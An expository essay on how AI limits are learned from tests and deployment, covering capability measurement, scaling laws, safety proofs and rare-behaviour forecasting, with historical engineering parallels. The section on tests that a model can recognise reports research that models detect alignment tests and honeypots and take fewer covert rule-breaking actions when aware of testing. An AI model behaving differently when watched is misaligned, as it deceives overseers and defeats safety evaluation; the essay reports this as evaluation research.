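# Finding the limits of AI systems through deployment experience

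## What counts as a limit, and what counts as experience

Engineers can calculate some of a machine's limits before they build it, but they find others only by running it and recording where it succeeds and fails. Much of what people know about the limits of artificial intelligence comes from running it. The developer of a large AI model does not fully know what the model can do, or where it becomes unsafe, until people have tried it. They try it first in tests before release and then in deployment, which means putting a system to real use, whether by the public, by selected customers or inside the company that built it. Deployment experience is the record of what people asked of the system during this use, what it did, and what went wrong.

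Suppose an accounting office starts using an AI agent, which is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, with little human direction. The agent can use the ledger, the office email and the bank login. The manager starts with small jobs and keeps a tally. Matching a day's invoices to orders takes a clerk half an hour, and the agent gets it right 20 times out of 20. Reconciling a month's accounts takes a clerk half a day, and the agent succeeds 17 times out of 20. The quarterly accounts take three days, and it succeeds 4 times out of 20. It has never succeeded on the annual accounts. Two of the three failures at the half-day job were wrong totals, which a clerk caught. In the third, the agent paid a supplier twice. The manager then bans the agent from making payments and requires a person to watch it on any job longer than an hour.

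Each line in the tally is a trial, one occasion on which a system meets a task and somebody can observe the outcome.

### Three kinds of limit

People who talk about "the limits of AI" usually conflate three boundaries that the office has reason to distinguish. The limit of ability is the point beyond which the agent cannot do a task reliably, or at all, however anyone uses it. For this office, it seems to lie somewhere between half a day's work and three days' work. The safe operating limit is the boundary of the conditions in which the agent's failures stay acceptably rare and mild. The manager's rule is an imposed limit, which keeps the system inside a chosen boundary wherever the real one lies. The manager can move this limit by rewriting a memo, but that doesn't make the agent more capable or its mistakes less harmful.

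The agent can do the half-day job, but the office still cannot safely leave it alone with the bank login. A task beyond the agent's ability, on the other hand, can be safe to hand over. If the agent's attempts at the annual accounts are obviously incomplete and the office discards them, it may accept nineteen bad drafts for the chance of one good one.

The rule is probably too strict for some work, since two-hour jobs may well go fine, and too loose for other work. It does not cover email, and sending a client's tax return to the wrong address takes a few seconds.

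Real users set their rules in much the same way. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they set limits task by task. They let the agent retrieve files and make plans freely but required confirmation before it sent an email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a much larger study, examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users relied less on approving each action and more on interrupting the agent, which they did in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

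Anthropic concluded that users grant less autonomy than the models can handle. In January 2026 the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 45 minutes. Outside testers estimated that one of the company's models could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. As the company points out, the turn lengths measure elapsed time, while the testers' estimate measures how long a human would need. The comparison still suggests that the limit users impose is well below the limit of the models' ability. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because a 50% success rate allows for many damaging failures.

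The five-hour estimate came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and its method is a formal version of the office tally. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which gives the probability of success at each task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

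Tasks of about the same length can fall on either side of an agent's limit. An agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An office that wants to leave an agent unattended would care more about the length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, which METR does not report. Measuring that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

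### Showing "can" and showing "cannot"

The zero beside the annual accounts is weaker evidence than the 20 beside the invoices. One example is enough to show that a system can do something, because only one way of getting it to do so has to exist, but a claim that it cannot covers every way of using it, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

A case from mathematics shows that one success can be enough to establish the positive claim. The Jacobian conjecture, as Ott-Heinrich Keller stated it in 1939, held roughly that a certain kind of formula can be reversed everywhere if it can be reversed near every point. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a formula in three variables that breaks this rule. Checking the formula takes minutes. Terence Tao's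 post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, sets out the whole check, which confirms that one determinant equals −2 and that the formula maps three different points to the same point. This success proved that a mathematician working with the model could find a counterexample, regardless of how often the model fails at such problems. It did not prove that they could do it again, which is a question about reliability.

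Failures are harder to interpret than successes. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Their best example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of memory flaw in software. The model first succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team then gave it a different scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies its tools and organises its steps, and it succeeded in 71% of cases with a single attempt and 100% with several.

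Trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, through prompts, tools or further training, is generally called elicitation. Sometimes it only means allowing the model more time. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reran standard tests with far larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from one million tokens to ten million raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied widely. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token cap.

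A larger budget does not always help. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling the usual budget added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a budget hundreds of times larger also added about 0.3 points. But a plateau under one method of elicitation isn't necessarily the model's limit. When McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit further answers on HealthBench and counted the best one, performance rose by about 14 points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a test configuration unless it includes an account of the elicitation behind it.

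Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed test alone is not strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. This is logically correct but seems a little too strong as practical advice. A hundred failures with a single prompt mean very little, but failures by many skilled people with varied tools and ample budgets do make the ability less likely. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how hard people have tried, and there is no agreed standard for that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes matching the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that there is no clear point at which to stop. A developer may release a model widely and later learn that a new technique gets more out of it than the safeguards allowed for. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023)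 already warned that models sometimes have abilities that researchers have not noticed.

Evidence about safety works the other way. The double payment was enough to show the manager that the danger was real, and no number of later clean runs could change that. A system is dangerous if it does harm in even one situation, so calling it safe is a claim about every situation it will meet. Clean runs can't fully establish that claim. For example, an agent that makes a costly mistake once in a thousand jobs has about a 60% chance of completing 500 jobs without one. Statisticians can use a clean record to calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, but that bound is always above zero.

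Some tests of AI models have this problem. In a "honeypot", testers give a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. They learn something definite if the model takes the chance, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that doesn't may simply have recognised the test.

Both asymmetries apply when the ability itself is the danger. Developers who argue that a model is safe to release often say that it cannot, for example, break into a well-defended network. Their evidence is usually that it tried and failed. This argument infers inability from a run of failures, then safety from inability, so it relies on the weak side of the evidence at both steps.

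### Why people measure abilities afterwards

All of this matters more because developers train models rather than building them to an exact list of abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. Developers first gather a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, whenever it makes a mistake. A language model typically practices predicting the next piece of text. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or answers that a program can check. Finally, developers combine the model with other software to make a usable system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built around several models.

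No one specifies during this process that the model must reconcile accounts. It may be able to anyway, because its training data contained a lot of bookkeeping and what helped it predict text also helps with ledgers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, contrast this with conventional safety engineering. The makers of an aircraft control system work from a precise specification, break the claim that the system is safe into smaller claims about its parts, and freeze the software once it is certified. They write that an AI model's abilities, by contrast, are "discovered after training", and that the model often keeps changing after release, sometimes through updates that the organisation using it does not control.

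The gap is widest for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, because by definition people have little experience with anything like them.

### Theory, tests and use

Knowledge of a system's limits can come from theory, from tests before release, or from operation. Theory means predicting what a system will do from general regularities. For AI, the best-known of these are scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its performance. The developer or an outside body runs pre-release evaluations, and nearly all the measurements above are tests of this sort or resemble them. Operational experience comes from deployment, and Lee and colleagues list it as a separate kind of evidence, alongside experiments and formal proofs.

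Part of the difference is quantity. METR (2026) enlarged its test suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and the testers had timed people on just five of those. By May, METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic, by contrast, sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built.

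The company used Claude to classify those actions and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000 in the sample, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Users also do things that test designers do not plan for. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

A large record has its own weaknesses. Anthropic could see each action only in isolation, and could not tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated. Many of the actions that looked riskiest were probably other people's safety tests. A million entries help only to the extent that they are comparable, meaning similar enough that the outcome of one is evidence about the others.

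The record also depends on what people allow an agent to do. Test designers can choose to give an agent a ten-hour task, but in use, the imposed limit determines which tasks it can attempt. Once the accounting office forbids the agent to make payments, the office will record no more double payments and will get no new evidence on whether the agent would still make them.

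## What theory and pre-release tests can settle in advance

Before release, developers can forecast roughly how well a model will predict text, and tests usually find common failures. Forecasts and tests do much worse on the questions that matter most for a release, such as whether the model will be able to help with a cyberattack, or how often it will do something harmful once millions of people use it. Developers therefore need a record of use to learn some of a model's limits.

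### Forecasting how well a model predicts text

Developers measure the success of pre-training by how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model reads the first three words and gives every possible next token a probability, and developers record the figure for "chocolate". They do this for every token in the test text, then average the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as unsure. For example, a loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, or to giving the right token a probability of about 40% every time.

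Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation on training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described the relationship with a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and C₀ and α are constants the researchers fitted to their experiments. They put α at about 0.05, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. Later versions of the formula add a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The formula also assumes that developers increase the model's size and its training data in the right proportions. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare size and data to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where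 too little of one limits the effect of adding more of the others.

A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so a developer can train a few small models, draw a line through their losses, and extend it to predict the loss of a far more expensive model before paying to train it. Ganguli and colleagues thought such predictions were turning model development from "artisanal trial-and-error" into something more like ordinary engineering.

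Ganguli and colleagues' main point, though, was that forecasting loss does not tell you how well a model will do at any particular task. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any given day. Loss is an average over a huge variety of text, of which three-digit sums are a tiny part.

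New abilities can seem to appear abruptly partly because of how people score the task. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and counts as right only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves about 0.6% of the problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the reported jumps become gradual under a score that gives partial credit. Partial credit helps a forecaster who already knows which task to watch. It helps much less with abilities nobody has thought to measure, and a user who needs a correct sum gets little from nine right steps out of ten.

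### The trend that bent in 2026

For years, outsiders could not check how well even loss extrapolated at the frontier, because the leading companies kept their figures secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, offering it as a shared measure for developers to use when setting safety standards. The record covers base models, which have finished pre-training but not gone through the later stages of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

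*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code and finds that two straight lines fit the data better than one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the earlier line would have predicted a drop of less than 0.02 over the next nine months. At the new rate, the drop over nine months is about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

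This shows how little an outsider can predict about next year's models from the scaling law. It doesn't refute the law, which relates loss to computation, whereas METR's chart tracks progress by date. But the law's fitted constants hold for one combination of architecture, data and training method, and developers keep changing that combination. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect on a small scale by combining model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computation, and better model designs 3.7 times. Outsiders often don't know the amount of computation either. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far below outside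 estimates.

OpenAI's acceleration also has a fairly mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then got two years of improvements at once, in a model from about March 2026. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat. It fits with *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in which Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-5.2 had a barely lower loss than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The measurement may be slightly off, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and delayed gains seem a more likely explanation than an artefact. But people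 found that explanation only afterwards, and the trend up to 2025 did not show when the delay would end.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not have settled the more important question of which abilities a model would have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI now expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. The forecast is much vaguer about what these capabilities will be than about roughly when they will appear.

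Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and training rewards its successes. In Faisal's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable.

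Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do "but not an upper bound". Barnett and Thiergart made the same argument about tests.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports two further objections from Kaplan in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A developer could easily evade a cap by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. A cap on pre-training alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Faisal adds that companies cannot compare their losses directly, since each uses its own test data and units.

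In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the capabilities index still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, someone who could predict future loss exactly would still fail to predict about half of the progress.

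### A proven limit and the way round it

Scaling laws are empirical patterns, and a new training method can break them. Researchers have also proved a few theorems about what models can compute, which hold as long as their assumptions do.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. To produce one token, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes every position at once. This design makes training fast, but it also fixes the number of operations that can happen in sequence, however long the input is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a single pass of such a model, with realistic limits on numerical precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows only polynomially with the input and whose gates can take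 majority votes.

Tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long list of swaps, each between two cups, is a problem that probably lies outside the class. The effect of each swap on the ball depends on where the earlier swaps left it, and there seems to be no way to process all the swaps in parallel. If there is none, as most complexity theorists believe but have not proved, then no transformer can answer correctly in one pass for lists of every length, however much data it is trained on.

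In practice, the model can easily get around this limit by writing down the ball's position after each swap, which makes every step trivial. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a longer written solution gives it more operations in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how much this adds, under some technical assumptions about the architecture. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow the cups and any other process that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

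The 2023 theorem is correct, but it applies only when a model answers without writing out its reasoning first, and few people now use models that way for hard problems. Current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and agents can also write a program and run it. The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a model with many layers may well follow a few dozen swaps without writing anything down. The more favorable 2024 results show that some setting of the weights would solve the problem, but training may never find it.

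### Proofs of safety

Some researchers want to prove that a system is safe, whatever it can do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building such a proof from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

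For the accounting agent, the specification could be that the office never pays the same invoice twice, and the world model could describe the ledger and the rules of the bank's payment system. Unlike a run of clean trials, a proof would cover every sequence of actions the agent might take, including those that no tester would think of. It could cover a small program that checks each payment before the bank receives it, so nobody would need to analyse the agent's billions of weights. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, add that people can check a proof mechanically even if they could never have found it. They could therefore ask a powerful AI that they don't trust to search for a proof, and they would need to trust only the checker.

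Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt the world model. Suppose a supplier sends one invoice twice under different numbers. The office pays twice, but the proof is still valid because the world model contains two invoices. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the gap between the model and the world is widest for the dangers people worry about most. For instance, proving that a new molecule cannot hurt anyone would require a far more complete model of human biology than anyone has.

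Supporters of the programme acknowledge that every guarantee is relative to a world model, and many of them would start with narrow applications. Much of the disagreement is about how many dangerous applications are narrow. The approach looks workable for payments but much less so for a general assistant that writes emails to strangers, because a verifier would need a precise definition of a harmful email. Even for payments, somebody has to find out whether the world model matches the world, and the office would probably discover the renumbered invoice only after paying it.

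### Rare behaviour and small tests

Tests avoid the problem of modelling the system, because they run the real one. Their main weakness is that they are small. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million conversations. The chance that this happens at least once in 10,000 test prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. If a hundred developers each tested such a model this way, about 99 of them would see nothing wrong. But in a service with 100 million conversations a day, the same behaviour would occur about 100 times a day, or once every 14 minutes. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing it even once would need about three million prompts. That may be affordable for short questions that a program can grade, but hardly for tasks that take an agent several hours.

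In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information out of a small test. An ordinary tester sends each prompt once and notes whether the model misbehaved. But answers vary between attempts, and a prompt the model usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. A prompt that works once in 10,000 attempts would look the same in such a test as one that works once in a billion. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that each prompt produces the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability.

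They then look at the prompts with the highest probabilities, since a few unusually effective prompts often account for most of the risk. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the best one indicates roughly how effective the top prompt in a thousand is, and the tenth best does the same for the top prompt in a hundred. Among 100,000 prompts there will probably be one that is more effective than any in the test. To estimate how effective, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, their method assumes that for large n

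−ln p(n) ≈ k × n^(−c)

where k and c are constants. On suitable logarithmic axes this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test and extend it.

Suppose, for example, that the top prompt in a hundred works 0.01% of the time and the top prompt in a thousand works 0.1% of the time. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the figure by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 5.2 and then 3.9. Converted back into a probability, 3.9 means that the top prompt in 100,000 should work about 2% of the time, some 20 times as often as the best prompt in the test. The last step is to calculate the chance that the service fails at least once, which is

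1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is the elicitation probability of one prompt. Even if every p is tiny, the total can be close to 1 when n is large.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the most effective of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, they did so 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

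The results are impressive for such small samples, but the misses were large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which is quicker to compute than the probability of a useful answer in general.

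A developer would have to make strong assumptions to rely on such a forecast. The test prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. Attackers must not adapt, although real ones usually change their approach when it fails. The developer must also know which behaviour to look for. Jones and colleagues report good forecasts over increases of up to a thousandfold, but going from 10,000 test prompts to the first day's 100 million conversations is a ten-thousandfold increase.

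### Tests that a model can recognise

The assumption that tests resemble real use is often false. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined code changes by recent agents that had passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a popular software engineering test. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. A developer can correct for this gap by asking maintainers to do the grading, but correcting for a model that can tell when it is in a test is harder.

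Recent AI models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, from tests of ability. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) report this in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, for which they had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests. Models often recognized the alignment tests because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a honeypot. This does not prove that they behave differently as a result, but Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that models do, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test. By altering that reasoning, they also showed that the awareness partly caused the difference.

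A larger test does not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If a model breaks a rule once in a thousand conversations with customers but never when it recognises a test, a developer could run three million recognisable prompts without seeing a violation. The forecasting method fails too, because it would extrapolate from elicitation probabilities that apply only to tests.

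One remedy is to build tests from records of real use. The developer takes stored conversations, removes personal details, and has the new model write the next reply in place of the old one. OpenAI proposed this in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), partly to make it harder for models to tell that they are being tested. Because the prompts come from real users, they look realistic and their mix matches what users send. Replaying an agent's work is harder, since the new agent may take a different action from the old one, and somebody then has to simulate how the bank or the customer would have responded.

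These tests also depend on earlier deployment. Jones and colleagues point out that data from a small trial release can make test prompts more like real ones but cannot account for changes over time. People ask more of a model as it becomes more capable, so replaying last year's conversations will miss the requests they make only once the new model is available.

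## How service experience set limits for boilers, ships, bridges and aircraft

Engineers relied on records of use long before anyone trained an AI model. They learned the limits of boilers, welded ships, suspension bridges and pressurised aircraft by running them and seeing some fail, much as the accounting office learned about double payments. Most of the designers' calculations were correct for what they covered, but each left something out, and the designers did not realise how much it mattered until something broke.

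### Steam boilers

By the early nineteenth century, an engineer could calculate the stress that steam puts on the wall of a cylindrical boiler:

stress = P × R / t

Here P is the pressure, R is the boiler's radius and t is the thickness of the plate. In a boiler three feet across, made of quarter-inch plate and running at 100 pounds per square inch, the stress is 7,200 pounds per square inch. Good iron plate could bear about seven times as much, so by this formula the boiler had a large safety margin.

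Boilers still exploded, and by 1838 explosions on steamboats had killed more than two thousand Americans. The Treasury estimated that year that the country had only about 800 steamboats. The formula was right, but using it required the true pressure and the true strength of the plate, and crews often knew neither. Safety valves stuck, or engineers weighted them down to get more speed. When water ran low, the exposed iron overheated and weakened.

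It was hard to tell which of these mattered, because people also had more exotic theories. One was that water touching hot iron broke down into hydrogen, which then blew up. *Boiler Explosions*, an online collection of historical documents, includes an 1872 article still rebutting a theory of "explosive electricity". In 1824 members of Congress discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats, but they had almost no information about boilers and the resolution died, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

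The Franklin Institute, a society of mechanics and inventors founded in Philadelphia that same year, set out to get the information. Sinclair (1966), in *Early research at the Franklin Institute*, dates its investigation to 1830–1837. The Treasury paid for the experiments, the first technical research the federal government had funded. The investigators heated a small boiler with glass windows in its ends and watched what happened. They found no hydrogen. They also found that the taps crews used to check the water level were misleading, because opening a tap lowered the pressure and made the water foam up. They showed that a gradual rise in pressure was enough by itself to cause a violent explosion.

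Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the second law introduced new safety devices, changed the rules for steamboat engineers and created a federal inspection service. In Britain, the engineer William Fairbairn investigated individual explosions. He traced one at Halifax in 1850 to a weak part of the boiler, and one at Blackburn in 1853, which killed seven people, to the boiler's poor condition (Electric Scotland). He then helped found an association in Manchester that inspected its members' boilers. In 1866 a company in Hartford, Connecticut, started selling inspection and insurance together. An insurer had good reason to keep careful records, since it paid for the explosions and its inspectors saw far more boilers than any one owner did.

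After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state wrote its own boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a national code in 1914. Its central formula was the old one, rearranged to give the highest pressure at which an owner may run a boiler:

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

S is the strength of the plate, and E is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the plate's. Engineers could measure both. F is the factor of safety, which the code set at five for new boilers. It allows for rust, bad plate, careless crews and whatever else the formula omits. No theory gives that number, so engineers chose it from experience of what had worked. ASME later reduced it to four and then to 3.5 as steel and inspection improved. The permitted pressure is an imposed limit, and engineers moved it as they learned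 more about where the safe operating limit was.

### Welded ships

Naval architects treated a ship's hull as a long beam that waves bend up and down, and they made the deck and bottom thick enough to keep the stress well below the strength of the steel. They knew that stress rises at sharp corners, such as those of a cargo hatch. But ordinary steel stretches before it breaks, so they expected the metal at a corner to stretch slightly and pass the load to the metal around it.

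During the Second World War, American shipyards saved time by welding ships' plates together instead of riveting them. According to the University of Kiel's *The Liberty Ships*, a yard could finish a Liberty cargo ship in about 50 days, less than a fifth of the time that older methods took. TWI, a British welding research organisation, counts 2,580 Liberty ships, 414 of the later Victory type and 530 T2 tankers built between 1941 and 1946.

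On the night of 16 January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* cracked in half at a dock in Portland, Oregon. The deck and sides fractured completely, and only the bottom plates held the ship together, according to the UNC Charlotte case study. The water was calm and the air temperature was 23°F (−5°C). Two months later a sister ship, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two outside New York in moderate seas. The Coast Guard asked for a board of investigation, which started work in April.

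The board eventually reviewed 4,694 ships, and people have drawn very different conclusions from its count. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* emphasises that only 25 of them fractured completely, or about one in 190. But about 970, or one in five, had cracked somewhere, and the University of Kiel gives a higher figure of 1,250. Very few ships broke, and 26 people died, a small number for a wartime fleet. But the hundreds of smaller cracks were near misses, and they gave investigators far more to study than the 25 worst cases.

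The U.S. Navy's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947) attributed the wartime ship fractures to steel that became brittle in the cold, combined with notches such as square hatch corners and flaws in the welds. The National Bureau of Standards tested samples from fractured ships and found that plates in which cracks had started absorbed less energy before breaking than plates in which cracks had stopped. Welding made the consequences worse because a crack in a riveted hull usually stops at the edge of a plate, but it can keep going in a welded hull, which is effectively one piece of metal. Shipyards rounded off the hatch corners and riveted in straps to stop cracks from spreading, and the rules for ship steel became stricter after the war. Williams and Meyerson's *Investigation of Fracture in the Tanker Capitan* found that a later fracture in an Argentine tanker resembled the wartime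 failures, and the committee that published it saw no reason to amend the board's conclusions.

A general theory came last. In the 1950s George Irwin, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, worked out how to calculate whether a crack in metal will spread. In the simplest case, the intensity of the stress at its tip is

K = σ × √(πa)

where σ is the stress in the surrounding plate and a is half the length of the crack. The crack runs when K reaches a value called the toughness of the steel, which falls in the cold. If cooling halves the toughness, then a plate under the same stress can tolerate a crack only a quarter as long. The wartime designers had compared σ with the strength of the steel, and their calculation contained neither a crack nor a temperature.

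### Suspension bridges

The deflection theory, which Leon Moisseiff helped introduce in the early 1900s, encouraged designers to build lighter suspension bridges. It accounts for how a heavy cable under tension resists changes in its shape. Because the cable helps keep the road level, the deck needs less stiffening than older methods required. The theory covers the weight of traffic and a steady push from the wind, but not how wind can set a bridge in motion.

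American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down* says that for many years the rule of thumb was to make the main span no more than 150 times as long as the stiffening was deep. The first design for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, had stiffening 25 feet deep, for a ratio of 112. Moisseiff, a consultant, argued that eight feet would be enough, which saved money and raised the ratio to 350. The span was also 72 times as long as the deck was wide. For the Golden Gate Bridge, STRUCTURE magazine (2018) gives a length-to-depth ratio of 168 and a length-to-width ratio of 47. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* says that Moisseiff's design fully met the accepted theory of its time.

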